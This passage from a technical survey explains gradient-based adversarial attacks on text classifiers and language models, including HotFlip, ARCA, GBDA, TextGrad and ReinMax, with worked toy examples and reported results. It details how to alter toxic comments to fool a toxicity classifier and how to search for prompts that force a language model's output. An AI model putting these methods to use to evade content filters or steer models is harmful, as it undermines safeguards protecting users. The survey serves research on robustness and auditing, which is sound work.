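| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 s |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 s |
| HotFlip+, beam of 3 | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 s |

The remaining 15% of the texts consist mostly of repeated profanities and need many changes. Nearly all of beam search's advantage over greedy search comes from those texts. On the other 85%, a wider beam hardly helps, but rechecking saves about half a substitution per text. HotFlip+ takes almost three times as long as the beam of 10. The extra time is reasonable for someone who wants to know the smallest number of edits that fools the classifier, but not for someone who needs many altered texts.

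### Random proposals with an exact test

With a shortlist, the attacker tries the substitution ranked K and ignores the one ranked K + 1. Random selection makes this cutoff less abrupt. *Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) developed a method of this kind, called Gibbs-with-gradients, for the more general task of sampling discrete objects x with probability proportional to exp(f(x)), where f is a differentiable function. If f is the attack score, high-scoring texts are sampled most often.

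Each step starts with the same first-order estimates that HotFlip uses. Write d(x→x′) for the estimated change in f. The sampler then

1. proposes a substitution at random, with probability q(x′|x) proportional to exp(d(x→x′)/2)
2. runs the model on the proposed text, and computes the gradient there as well
3. accepts the proposal with probability min(1, exp(f(x′) − f(x)) · q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)), and otherwise stays at x.

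The acceptance test uses the true scores of both texts, so it serves as the recheck. It also uses the probability of proposing the reverse move, which ensures that the sampler visits each text as often as the target distribution requires, however bad the estimates are.

At aa, the estimates are 6 for ca, 2 for ba and 0 for the other two texts. The sampler therefore proposes ca 81% of the time and ba 11%. It accepts ca only 4.5% of the time, because the true score there is −3, but it always accepts ba. In a single step, it is therefore about three times as likely to move to ba as to ca. Unlike the search with K = 1, it cannot get stuck at aa permanently. In the long run, it spends 97% of its time on bc and cc, the two texts that change the label. The method doesn't limit the number of edits, so an attacker who must stay close to the original text would have to subtract a penalty for each edit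 from f.

Dividing by 2 lets the score guide the proposal without making its moves too hard to reverse. If the proposal used the true change Δ divided by some number τ, the acceptance ratio would contain the factor exp((1 − 2/τ)Δ). With a small τ, the proposal favours steep climbs that the sampler would rarely propose to undo, so the acceptance test tends to reject them. With a large τ, the score has little effect on the proposal. At τ = 2 the factor equals 1, leaving only the ratio of two normalising sums, which is close to 1 when similar score changes are available from neighbouring texts.

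Grathwohl and colleagues prove that the sampler with estimated changes is at least c = exp(−½LD²) times as efficient as the version with exact changes, where L bounds how fast the gradient changes and D is the longest distance that one substitution can cover. The quantity ½LD² is the curvature bound from the previous section. For a weakly coupled model of a magnet on a square grid, c is 0.67 regardless of the grid's size. In the small classifier, with distances measured between embeddings, L is about 2.4 and D is 3, so c is about 0.00002 and the guarantee is almost empty. The guarantee is much stronger when substitutions cover short distances and the function curves gently.

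Gibbs-with-gradients saves a lot of computation when each position has many possible values. For images whose pixels take 256 values, it needs two evaluations of the model per step, whereas ordinary Gibbs sampling needs 256 because it redraws one pixel at a time from its exact probabilities.

### Averaging over reference tokens

Rechecking leaves the ranking as it was. To improve the ranking, an attacker can stop relying on the slope at the token that happens to occupy the position. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, do this in a search algorithm called ARCA. It puts k randomly chosen reference tokens r₁, …, r_k into the position in turn, leaves the rest of the text alone, and computes the gradient g(rⱼ) at the position's embedding each time. Each reference gives its own straight-line prediction of the score of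 a candidate token v:

S(v) ≈ S(rⱼ) + (e_v − e_rⱼ) · g(rⱼ).

Averaging the k predictions gives

S(v) ≈ (1/k) Σⱼ e_v · g(rⱼ) + C,

where C collects the terms that do not involve v. ARCA works on one position at a time, so it can drop C without affecting the order of the candidates. An attacker who wants to compare substitutions at different positions has to keep it. The k gradients fit into one batch, and after ranking the vocabulary ARCA rechecks the best candidates exactly.

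In the small classifier, when the second character is *a*, the slope at the first position is 2 if the first character is *a*, 0 if it is *b* and −4 if it is *c*. The average slope over all three references is −2/3.

| First character (second is a) | a | b | c | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0 | 1 | −3 | b, a, c |
| Estimate from the gradient at a | 0 | 2 | 6 | c, b, a |
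| Estimate from the averaged gradient, without C | 0 | −0.67 | −2 | a, b, c |

Averaging correctly moves c from first place to last, but it still ranks b below a, so an attacker using averaging alone would leave the text unchanged. Rechecking the top two characters identifies b as the better choice.

No choice of references could have put b first, because b lies between a and c, and a linear estimate in one dimension either rises or falls along the line. The same holds in higher dimensions for any token whose embedding is a weighted average of other tokens' embeddings. A linear estimate can never rank such a token above all of those others, so only rechecking can put it first.

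Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging helps in two ways. It may reduce the variance of the first-order estimate, and it may describe the score better across the whole vocabulary, since a single gradient becomes less accurate with distance. The gradient at the current text contains no sampling noise, so "variance" in the first conjecture can be read as the change in slope as the search moves from one token to another. The slope is 2 at aa and −4 at ca, which is why HotFlip can alternate between the two texts forever. The averaged slope is −2/3 from either starting point. Drawing the references at random does add sampling noise. The slope from a single random reference has a variance of 6.2 around that average, and averaging 32 independent draws reduces the variance to 0.19.

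The evidence comes from language models. Jones and colleagues searched for prompts that would make GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continue with a specified text of one to three tokens. They compared ARCA with AutoPrompt, which takes one gradient at the current token. Both methods rechecked 32 candidates. For three-token targets taken from online comments, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%, counting only the targets that at least one method reached. When the targets were the names of the 100 US senators, the rates were 72% and 58%, or 55% and 30% when prompts could contain only lowercase tokens. Because the target text was fixed, averaging was the only part of ARCA that could change the ranking. ARCA computed 32 gradients for every one that AutoPrompt computed, but it still finished sooner. We can't tell from these results which of the two conjectured reasons explains ARCA's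 advantage.

### Taking the gradient at a mask

Averaging over many references is one way to make the slope independent of the current token. Another is to use a single neutral reference. BERT and similar models have a mask token, which stands for a missing word in their original training. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need* (a different Xu from the lead author of *Elephant in the Room*), place the mask at each position in turn and compute the gradient at the mask's embedding. For position k and candidate word w, the estimate is

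u(w, k) = log f(y | masked text) + (e_w − e_mask) · g_k,

where f(y | ·) is the classifier's probability for the correct class y and g_k is the gradient of its logarithm. A low value marks a promising substitution. The formula keeps the constant that ARCA drops, so it can compare words across positions. It needs one forward and one backward pass for every position in the text, where HotFlip needs one of each for the whole text.

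The small classifier has no mask. If it had one with the value 4/3, the mean of its three characters, the slope at the first position would be 2 − 8/3 = −2/3, which is ARCA's average. The two agree only because S is quadratic and the mask's value equals the vocabulary mean. Training determines a real mask's embedding, which may be far from the words an attacker wants to try.

Xu and colleagues define robustness to single-word changes as the share of sentence–word pairs for which substituting the word into the sentence, at any position, never changes the classifier's answer. Their search runs the classifier on each substitution, starting with those estimated most likely to succeed, and stops after a fixed number of consecutive failures. A second round tries words that have already worked on other sentences of the same class, each at its most promising position. A pair counts as robust if the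 search finds no successful substitution, even if one exists, so the result is an upper bound.

They also computed the exact answer for two BERT classifiers by trying every word at every position, which took 197 GPU hours for news topics and 115 for film reviews. The classifiers were robust on 90.9% of the news pairs and 83.8% of the review pairs, compared with 91.5% and 86.4% in the paper's main comparison. If the main comparison used the shortened search, as seems likely, that search found about 93% of the vulnerable news pairs and 84% of the vulnerable review pairs. Neither measure requires the altered sentence to be fluent or keep its meaning, so a human reader would also change the label for some of these pairs.

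For the same amount of time per sentence, the search with masks came closer to the exact value than one that used the gradient at the original words. A news text in the study averages 43 words, so masking adds about 40 gradient computations, while the search may run the classifier on thousands of candidates before it stops. The queries saved by trying candidates in a better order outweigh the added gradient computations. This is not the case for training on altered texts, where the researchers make only one substitution per text and check none, so they went back to the unmasked gradient.

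### Averaging over whole texts

ARCA and the mask both change one position and keep the others fixed. At aa, this gives no signal for the second position, because the slope there is 0 whichever character is the reference. An attacker who plans to change several tokens can instead average over texts in which all the positions vary.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses such an average in a method called Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS). The method estimates how often a random input makes a language model produce a particular token, when the true probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce the event, so ITGIS draws inputs from a different token distribution that makes it more common, then corrects the estimate for the change.

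It builds that distribution from average slopes. The score of token v at position i is

sᵢ(v) = average of ∂M/∂xᵢ(v) over texts sampled from q,

where M is the model's logit for the rare token. The new probabilities are

qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T),

with p the original distribution and T a temperature that controls how strongly the scores count. Since s depends on q and q depends on s, the method alternates. It starts with all the scores at zero, samples a batch of texts, averages their gradients, updates the probabilities and samples again. A moving average gives each earlier batch 0.9 times the weight of the one after it.

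In the small classifier, we start with all characters equally likely in both positions and use S instead of M. Averaged over the nine texts, the slope is 2/3 in the first position and 4/3 in the second, compared with 2 and 0 at aa. The scores for a, b and c are therefore (0, 0.67, 2) in the first position and (0, 1.33, 4) in the second. With T = 1, one update raises the probability of cc, the highest-scoring text, from 11% to 66%.

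These averages still contain the error of the linear approximation. Under the same distribution, averaging the attack scores directly (covered in a later section) ranks b above c in the first position, while the averaged gradient ranks c well above b. In the second position, the two kinds of average agree on every difference between characters, because S is linear in z₂. The averaged gradient also reflects the effect of many simultaneous changes. It gives its highest score to c in the second position, but an attacker who starts at aa and may change only one character gains nothing from that change, because ac scores 0.

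To obtain ground truth for the rare-output problem, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs (about four billion) from each of eight distributions through each of three small transformers. They then gave every method a budget of 2¹⁶ model calls (about 65,000). ITGIS did best on the smaller models. On the larger ones it lost to a method that changes a text one substitution at a time, using gradient-based proposals and an acceptance test much like those of Gibbs-with-gradients. Wu and Hilton believe that larger models depend more on combinations of tokens, which ITGIS cannot represent because it averages slopes separately at each position. Their largest model had only four layers, so ITGIS would probably also lose on a modern classifier with a dozen or more.

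The experiment tests the averaged gradients only indirectly. The final estimate weights each sampled text by the ratio of its original probability to its probability under the new sampling distribution q, so the estimate is unbiased for any q that can produce all the relevant texts. A misleading gradient therefore wastes samples and makes the estimate noisier.

### How accurate is the ranking?

All of these methods need the estimate to rank enough good substitutions near the top. The most direct test of this is the experiment by Cardoso and colleagues on features of Gemma 2 2B, cited in the previous section. They selected 50 features from different layers of the model. For each feature, they had already run six searches for a ten-token prompt that activates it, and they used the most and least successful of these. They replayed the recorded prompts from both searches and generated 128 new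 substitutions. Half were drawn at random from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates. The other half came from the tokens the model itself predicted as most probable, up to a combined probability of 95%. They then counted the substitutions that actually raised the activation and noted the gradient rank of each.

As the previous section reported, the number of improvements barely varied within the top 1,024 ranks. This is partly because the shortlist covers only the top 0.4% of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and a ranking can be informative overall but still fail to order its best candidates. An attacker who tries only the top ten therefore misses most of the improvements in the shortlist. Sampling from a long shortlist and rechecking the sample makes better use of it.

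The substitutions from the model's own predictions covered the rest of the vocabulary. Many of the successful ones ranked near the top by gradient, and others were spread almost evenly across the middle ranks. A second cluster at the very bottom consisted of punctuation and formatting tokens that the estimate had undervalued. The estimate also favoured certain common tokens more than chance would explain.

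This second set of counts needs care because counting successes by rank mixes how often a token worked with how often the researchers tried it. A language model predicts punctuation often, so punctuation makes up a large part of the sample. The samples drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary do not have this problem, and in them better ranks did yield more improvements. The blind spot for punctuation may still be real. An evaluator whose rules allow punctuation changes can cover it with little extra computation by adding those few tokens to every shortlist and rechecking them with the other candidates.

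Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, mixes gradient candidates with the model's predictions. It reached a higher activation than a purely gradient-guided search on 70.4% of 486 features, but it also starts from better prompts, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the mixing alone. Results also vary by chance. When the researchers restarted the gradient-guided search from the same prompt, the best and worst results typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation found in ordinary text. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that no good substitution exists.

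None of this was measured on a text classifier. The nearest equivalent is the exhaustive count by Xu and colleagues, which suggests that a ranked search with a generous stopping rule finds most of the single-word changes that work. The count does not show how accurate the ranking is at each position.

### Learning to predict the gradient or the edit

HotFlip attacks each text without using the results of earlier attacks. Gil and colleagues trained a second network to imitate it. They ran HotFlip on each of the 13,815 toxic comments in the training set until the classifier gave the correct label a probability below 15%, and recorded every substitution. This produced between 46,000 and 64,000 examples, depending on the search they imitated. The second network takes a comment and outputs a position and a new character, without needing a gradient from the classifier.

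The version trained on HotFlip+ needed 5.05 substitutions per text on average, compared with 3.2 for HotFlip+ itself and 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of 10. It took about 0.06 seconds per text, making it 39 times as fast as that beam search and 108 times as fast as HotFlip+. On the easier 85% of the texts it needed 1.88 substitutions, fewer than any version of HotFlip without rechecking. The network therefore kept some of the benefit of the slower search it was trained to copy. For another version of the network, annotators judged 87.6% of the altered comments toxic, against 89.8% of unaltered toxic comments, so most of the edits left the meaning intact.

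The network applies its first choice without checking it, so each mistake adds an edit. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) keeps the check and replaces only the backward pass, using a linear prediction of the gradient from the hidden states already computed by the forward pass. In searches over tokens, this method processed roughly 1.5 to 3 times as many texts per second. The paper's headline figure, a 532% increase, is for attacks that alter embeddings directly and produce no text. The gain is smaller for tokens because the search must still run the model on every shortlisted candidate.

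Because of those same runs, the predicted gradient doesn't have to be precise. It is only used to shortlist candidates, and the search chooses among them by their true loss. At aa in the small classifier, any positive prediction for the first slope puts ca and ba on a shortlist of two, as long as the prediction for the second slope stays at 0. The true first slope is 2, but a prediction of 0.5 or 5 gives the same shortlist. If the prediction for the first slope were negative, the shortlist would hold ab and ac, which both score 0, and the search would stop at aa.

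## Optimising a relaxed token distribution

Most of the attacks described so far change one text at a time by substituting whole tokens. An attacker can instead adjust the probabilities of a token distribution until texts sampled from it fool the classifier. These probabilities can change by small amounts at every position at once, much as pixels do in an attack on an image. Adjusting them requires the gradient of the expected score, but computing it exactly takes too many queries, so attacks estimate it. Some give the classifier mixtures of tokens, while others give it real sampled texts and approximate the derivative of the sampling step.

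### From one text to a distribution

The attacker now searches for the token distribution with the highest expected score. This maximum equals the highest score of any single text, because an average cannot exceed the highest score in it, and a distribution can put all its probability on the best text. In the small classifier, the best text is cc and both maximums are 6.

Small changes in probability can also avoid a bad intermediate text. Suppose that nearly all the probability is on aa. The expected-score gradient for the first character is then close to 0, 1 and −3, the true scores of aa, ba and ca, so probability moves from a to b. Once b is likely as the first character, c becomes the best second character, because bc scores 4. With c as the second character, the gradient entries for the first are about 0, 4 and 6, so probability moves from b to c and the search ends at cc without ever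 making ca likely.

A real attacker would have to estimate the gradients along this route. The attacker also has to keep the probabilities non-negative and make them add up to 1 at each position. A common solution is to store a table Θ of unrestricted numbers, one for each token at each position, and turn them into probabilities with the softmax function:

πᵢⱼ = exp(Θᵢⱼ) / Σᵥ exp(Θᵢᵥ).

### The Gumbel-softmax

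Sampling a token from these probabilities prevents backpropagation to Θ, because a tiny change in Θ usually leaves the sampled token the same and occasionally switches it to another. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) replaced the sampled token with a random mixture of tokens that changes smoothly with Θ.

Their method starts from an exact way to sample. For each token, draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute the noise g = −log(−log u), which follows a Gumbel distribution. Add the noise to Θ and pick the token with the largest total. This picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. The Gumbel-softmax then replaces "pick the largest" with a second softmax:

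wᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T).

The temperature T controls how closely the weights resemble a one-hot vector. Suppose Θ is 0 for all three characters and the noise is 0.2 for a, 1.0 for b and 0.5 for c. Exact sampling would pick b. At T = 1 the weights are 0.22, 0.49 and 0.30, and at T = 0.1 they are 0.00, 0.99 and 0.01. As T increases, all the weights approach one third, whatever the noise or Θ.

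The mixture enters the classifier at the embedding layer, as a weighted average of the tokens' embeddings:

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ eⱼ.

With the weights above, z is 1.37 at T = 1 and 1.01 at T = 0.1, close to b's value of 1. The backward pass can now run from the attack score through z and w to Θ. The noise does not depend on Θ, so it acts as a constant.

### The gap between mixtures and texts

A mixture can have a much higher attack score than the texts it represents. When all three characters are equally likely in both positions, the average embedding at each position is 4/3 and the mixture scores 8/3 (2.67), while the nine possible texts average 10/9 (1.11).

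The difference of 14/9 comes from the term −z₁². Averaging the embeddings first gives the square of the mean, while averaging the scores gives the mean of the squares, which is larger by the variance of z₁, here 14/9. In general, to second order, the mixture's score exceeds the average score by −½S″ times the variance, and S″ is −2 in the small classifier. The term z₁z₂ adds nothing to the gap because the two characters vary independently. If the score curved upwards, the mixture's score would be lower than the average.

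The optimiser can exploit the gap. With c fixed in second place, the relaxed score is 5z₁ − z₁², which peaks at z₁ = 2.5. A mixture of 25% b and 75% c reaches this peak and scores 6.25, more than any real text. Texts sampled with the same probabilities average 5.5. A mixture of one sixth a and five sixths c has the same embedding and so also scores 6.25, but its texts average 5.

The gap can also make a failed attack look successful if an evaluator scores the mixture itself, which nobody can type as an input. If each position holds 5/12 a and 7/12 c, the mixture scores 3.5, which is past the threshold of 3. But the only sampled text that changes the label is cc, which comes up 34% of the time.

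Lowering the temperature narrows the gap but makes the gradient noisier. The table shows this for the earlier example, where the first token is equally likely to be a or c and the second is a. It gives the average score of Gumbel-softmax mixtures at several temperatures, and the mean and variance of the gradient with respect to the entry of Θ for c.

| Temperature | Average score | Average gradient | Variance of the gradient |
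|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | −1.28 | −0.74 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | −1.48 | −0.75 | 104 |
| Real texts | −1.5 | −0.75 | |

At a low temperature, most draws put nearly all the weight on one character, and a small change in Θ barely affects the weights. In the few draws that are near ties, the weights change at a rate proportional to 1/T. The average therefore depends on rare, large values. With 10 draws per step at T = 0.1, the estimate's standard deviation is about 1, which is larger than the true gradient.

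Jang and colleagues handle this trade-off by starting at a high temperature and lowering it to a small value above zero, which was 0.5 in one set of experiments on images. The gap also closes if the optimiser makes one token in each position much more likely than the rest, because the mixtures are then nearly one-hot at any moderate temperature. The relaxed objective doesn't guarantee this, as the mixture that scores 6.25 shows.

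### GBDA

Guo and colleagues' Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) uses the Gumbel-softmax to attack transformer classifiers. It stores Θ as a matrix with one row for each position and one column for each vocabulary token. All entries start at 0 except those of the original tokens, which start at 12 or 15. For BERT, which has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, each original token therefore starts with a probability of about 84% or 99%.

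GBDA then minimises the average of three terms over the sampled mixtures:

L(Θ) = margin loss + λ₁ · fluency loss + λ₂ · similarity loss.

The margin loss is the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong logit, plus a constant κ, with negative values set to zero. It reaches zero once a wrong class leads by κ. The researchers tried κ values of 3, 5 and 10. A larger κ leaves some room for that lead to shrink when real texts replace the mixtures.

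The fluency loss comes from a language model that predicts each token from the ones before it. For a mixture, the loss at each position is the average of the tokens' penalties, weighted by their shares. The language model must use the same vocabulary as the classifier. BERT does not predict tokens this way, so the researchers trained a separate model with BERT's vocabulary.

The similarity loss uses BERTScore, which matches each original token to the most similar token in the new text by comparing vectors that depend on the surrounding words. Rare words receive more weight. Both losses are differentiable, so they need no separate search over permitted words. However, they only penalise changes and do not limit how many tokens can change.

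For each text, the attack runs as follows:

1. Draw 10 Gumbel-softmax mixtures from the current Θ.
2. Run them through the classifier, the language model and the similarity model.
3. Average the losses, run the backward pass and update Θ with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each entry.
4. After 100 updates, sample up to 100 real texts from the softmax probabilities, stopping at the first one that the classifier gets wrong.

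The optimisation therefore puts 1,000 mixtures through the classifier. Guo and colleagues report a run time of about 20 seconds per text. Step 4 samples each token from the ordinary probabilities, so the final check uses real inputs and the gap between mixtures and real inputs does not affect the reported success rate. If all the samples fail, the distribution may still contain a successful text that the sampling missed.

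A classifier normally receives a string and splits it into tokens, which may differ from the tokens GBDA sampled. For example, GBDA might sample "jui" followed by "cy", which the tokeniser then splits into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and the researchers split the strings again before calculating accuracy.

GBDA can replace tokens but not insert or delete them, because each row of Θ always produces exactly one token. Guo and colleagues describe the matrix as highly over-parameterised. For a 40-token text with BERT's vocabulary, it has 1.2 million entries, though most successful adversarial texts differ from the original in only a few tokens.

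### GBDA's results

The researchers attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. DBPedia contains encyclopedia articles to sort by topic, Yelp contains reviews of businesses, and IMDB contains reviews of films. The April 2021 preprint and the version published that November give slightly different accuracies for BERT.

| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | After attack, preprint | After attack, published |
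|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 99.2% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| AG News | 95.1% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 3.0% | 1.8% |

For comparison, BERT-Attack, which replaces words with suggestions from BERT and chooses them by querying the classifier, reduced accuracy on AG News to 10.6%. The starting accuracy for this comparison is 94.2% in the preprint and 95.1% in the published version. GBDA used the classifier's gradients, whereas BERT-Attack used only its output scores.

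Guo and colleagues also tested GBDA without access to the target's gradients. They optimised the distribution against a GPT-2 classifier and tried samples from it on BERT, using only BERT's predicted labels. Accuracy on AG News fell to 8.8% after an average of 107 queries, while BERT-Attack needed 213. This is a better test of a black-box attack, although GBDA still needed a classifier trained on the same news data. When the attacker's classifier was trained on IMDB and the target on Yelp, both based on BERT, accuracy on Yelp fell from 97.3% only as far as 19.3%.

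These experiments used models from 2018 and 2019, and the results depend heavily on the weight of the similarity term. In *TEXTGRAD*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) retested GBDA and found that it succeeded on 70% of AG News texts, compared with about 96% according to the published accuracies. They set the similarity weight to 200, the top of the original range, because lower weights produced poor texts. The high weight may therefore explain the lower success rate, though the classifiers and test conditions could also have contributed.

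The fluency term can improve grammar without preserving the facts. In one news item about Turkey's talks with the European Union, GBDA changed "Turkey" to "Barcelona" and "European Commission" to "eurozone Union", and the classifier's prediction changed from World to Business. Without the fluency term, the attack produced fragments such as "Thecom Commission".

### The straight-through estimator

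An attacker can avoid feeding mixtures to the classifier by using the straight-through estimator, which samples real tokens for the forward pass and uses a smooth substitute only in the backward pass. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, who proposed treating a hard threshold as the identity function during backpropagation.

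Researchers use the name "straight-through estimator" for more than one method. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes crudely replacing a missing derivative with a constant from using an estimator derived for random binary neurons by approximating a finite difference with a straight line. For tokens, a common version computes the gradient at the sampled one-hot vector and multiplies it by the derivative of the softmax probabilities. Another version, straight-through Gumbel-softmax, samples a real token with Gumbel noise and uses the derivative of the corresponding mixture.

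The exact gradient depends on differences between the true scores of pairs of tokens. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* that, on average, the softmax version of the straight-through estimator replaces each difference with its first-order estimate at the sampled token. The estimator therefore averages HotFlip's estimates over texts drawn from the distribution, and its bias comes from the same curvature error that affects HotFlip's choice of token.

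Suppose that the first character is a with probability 0.9 and c with probability 0.1, and that the second is always a. The exact gradient of the expected score with respect to the entry of Θ for c is

0.1 × 0.9 × (S(ca) − S(aa)) = 0.09 × (−3) = −0.27.

It correctly lowers the probability of c. The straight-through estimator uses an estimated difference of 6 and returns 0.54 if the sample is aa, and uses −12 and returns −1.08 if the sample is ca. The average is 0.9 × 0.54 − 0.1 × 1.08 = 0.38, so the attacker mistakenly raises the probability of c. Taking more samples would reduce the noise in this estimate but would not correct its sign.

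The 2013 paper calls the estimator "clearly" biased but notes that it has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, though this is not guaranteed for deeper networks. A text classifier applies many layers after the embedding, so an attacker cannot rely on the sign. The bias can also cancel. In this example, when a and c are equally likely, the straight-through average is exactly the right value, −0.75, because the errors at the two ends of a quadratic curve are equal and opposite.

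### TextGrad

TextGrad, an attack on text classifiers by Hou and colleagues, uses hard samples in this way. It shortlists 50 candidate tokens for each position. A masked language model such as BERT proposes them based on the original sentence, and filters then remove antonyms, stop words and word fragments. Each position has a probability of changing, and each candidate has a probability of being chosen if the position changes. The probabilities of changing may sum to at most 25% of the number of words.

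Each of TextGrad's 20 steps proceeds as follows:

1. Sample R = 20 real texts by choosing which positions to change and which candidates to put there.
2. Run the classifier on each text, backpropagate, and average the 20 gradients.
3. Take a step along the average gradient, scaled to a fixed length.
4. Project the result back to valid probabilities.

The projection is necessary because TextGrad adjusts the probabilities directly, without a softmax. In the small classifier, suppose both characters start out equally likely to be a, b or c. The average one-hot slopes for the first character are (0, 0.67, 2), as in the ITGIS example, and adding a tenth of them to its probabilities gives 0.33, 0.40 and 0.53. These add up to 1.27, so the projection subtracts about 0.09 from each and returns 0.24, 0.31 and 0.44. If a value would fall below zero, the projection sets it to zero and adjusts the others.

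Both a and b lose probability to c. Moving probability from a to b would have raised the expected score more, so TextGrad's averaged gradients have the same linear error as those of ITGIS.

TextGrad's objective combines a margin loss with a penalty for tokens that the masked language model finds unlikely. Once the classifier mislabels the text, the margin loss is zero and only the fluency penalty affects the gradient. After optimising, TextGrad samples 20 texts and keeps the most fluent one that fools the classifier. If none does, it restarts from different probabilities, up to 10 times. Each attempt takes 400 forward and backward passes before the final sampling.

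The success rates below are for attacks on BERT classifiers. HotFlip, greedy search and TextGrad used the same method to propose candidates, and greedy search chose among those candidates by querying the classifier.

| Attack | Film reviews (SST-2) | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 56.1% | 49.3% |
| Greedy search | 87.8% | 60.4% |
| GBDA | 85.7% | 70.3% |
| TextGrad, no restarts or sampling | 78.3% | 54.2% |
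| TextGrad, no restarts | 90.3% | 68.9% |
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 74.5% |

Sampling real texts during the search raised the success rate by 12 points on film reviews and 15 on news, while restarts added 3 and 6. The gain from sampling is the most direct evidence here that the gap between continuous variables and texts matters. The comparison between TextGrad and GBDA is less controlled, because GBDA has no fixed limit on changes and chooses from the whole vocabulary. TextGrad took 3.65 seconds per film review and GBDA took 11.44. A gradient-free attack using Bayesian optimisation matched TextGrad on AG News, with a success rate of 74.7%.

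The success rates are considerably lower if we count only the altered texts that people still give the original label. Hou and colleagues took 100 film reviews that both TextGrad and a rival attack had successfully altered, and asked four annotators to label them as positive or negative. On average, the annotators gave TextGrad's versions the original label only 43.5% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so TextGrad probably reversed the sentiment of many reviews, and the classifier was right to change its answer for those.

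Training a classifier on texts altered by TextGrad raised its accuracy under the attack from 6% to 51%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 93% to 80%. Training on embeddings altered by projected gradient descent gave only 10% accuracy under the attack. This agrees with the earlier results for news and domain names, where resistance to altered vectors gave limited protection against altered texts.

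### ReinMax and its successor

Liu and colleagues designed ReinMax to reduce the bias of the straight-through estimator. Its average uses the slopes at both tokens when comparing two of them, where straight-through uses the slope at only one. For tokens i and j, the estimated difference in score is

S(i) − S(j) ≈ ½(gᵢ + gⱼ) · (xᵢ − xⱼ),

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients at the two one-hot vectors xᵢ and xⱼ. This formula is exact when the score is quadratic along the line between the tokens. Going from aa to ca, the two slopes predict changes of 6 and −12, whose average is the true change of −3.

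ReinMax does not run the classifier at both tokens for every sample. It draws one token and computes one gradient, then combines two versions of the straight-through formula. One uses the original probabilities π, and the other uses (π + D)/2, the midpoint between π and the sampled one-hot vector D:

ReinMax = 2 × (straight-through with (π + D)/2) − ½ × (straight-through with π).

Over many samples, this combination has the same average as the two-slope formula. Applied to the earlier example, it gives:

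| First character sampled | Probability | Straight-through | ReinMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| c | 0.1 | −1.08 | −5.40 |
| **Average** | | 0.38 | −0.27 |
| **Variance** | | 0.24 | 2.92 |

ReinMax's gradient estimate is right on average, but most samples still give a gradient that points the wrong way. The one sample in ten that contains c corrects the average. This problem would be extreme for an attack that starts close to the original text, as GBDA does, because each alternative token starts with a tiny probability.

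ReinMax's gradients were closer in direction to the exact gradient than those of the other estimators on a small image model. The model's variables had only 4,096 combinations, so the exact gradient could be computed from all of them. On ListOps, a task that involves parsing nested lists of operations, ReinMax raised test accuracy from 66.3% to 68.1%, a modest gain given that repeated runs varied by about a point. It did better than methods related to the unbiased score-function estimator, covered in the next section, on harder problems but worse on simple ones with large batches.

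A temperature of 1 or below reduces the bias of straight-through Gumbel-softmax. For ReinMax and the plain straight-through estimator, Liu and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1 or above, where raising it smooths the estimates but makes them somewhat less accurate.

Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, tried to reduce ReinMax's variance. On a small image model, ReinMax had a standard deviation of 7.4, compared with 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. They traced the difference to the midpoint (π + D)/2, which changes with every sampled token. Replacing the sampled D with the most probable token lowered the standard deviation to 2.9, but added so much bias that the method no longer worked.

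The ReinMax-Rao estimator replaces the noisy term with an average over several draws of Gumbel noise that would all have selected the same token. This requires no extra runs of the classifier, but estimators of this type are generally about three times slower. A second version, ReinMax-CV, uses two correlated estimates to cancel some of the noise, and its bias is between those of ReinMax and ReinMax-Rao.

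Both new versions performed well on image models, and ReinMax-Rao did best in the two settings with the most categories per variable (16 and 64). It might therefore suit text, where a position can have thousands of possible tokens. But neither paper tests the estimators on attacks, and even an unbiased gradient would not keep the altered text fluent or preserve its meaning.

### DILMA

GBDA and TextGrad fit separate probabilities to each position. DILMA, introduced by Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021) in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, instead adjusts the weights of a masked language model. This model outputs the token distribution, so the probabilities at each position depend on the whole input sentence.

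DILMA computes its gradients on a substitute classifier, so it does not need the target's. The substitute is a small recurrent network trained on half the data, and the target is RoBERTa, a transformer trained on all of it. Another network estimates the word-level edit distance between the original and altered sentences, because the true distance is a whole number with no useful derivative. Minimising the loss lowers the substitute's confidence in the correct class and, in one version, keeps the estimated number of edits close to one.

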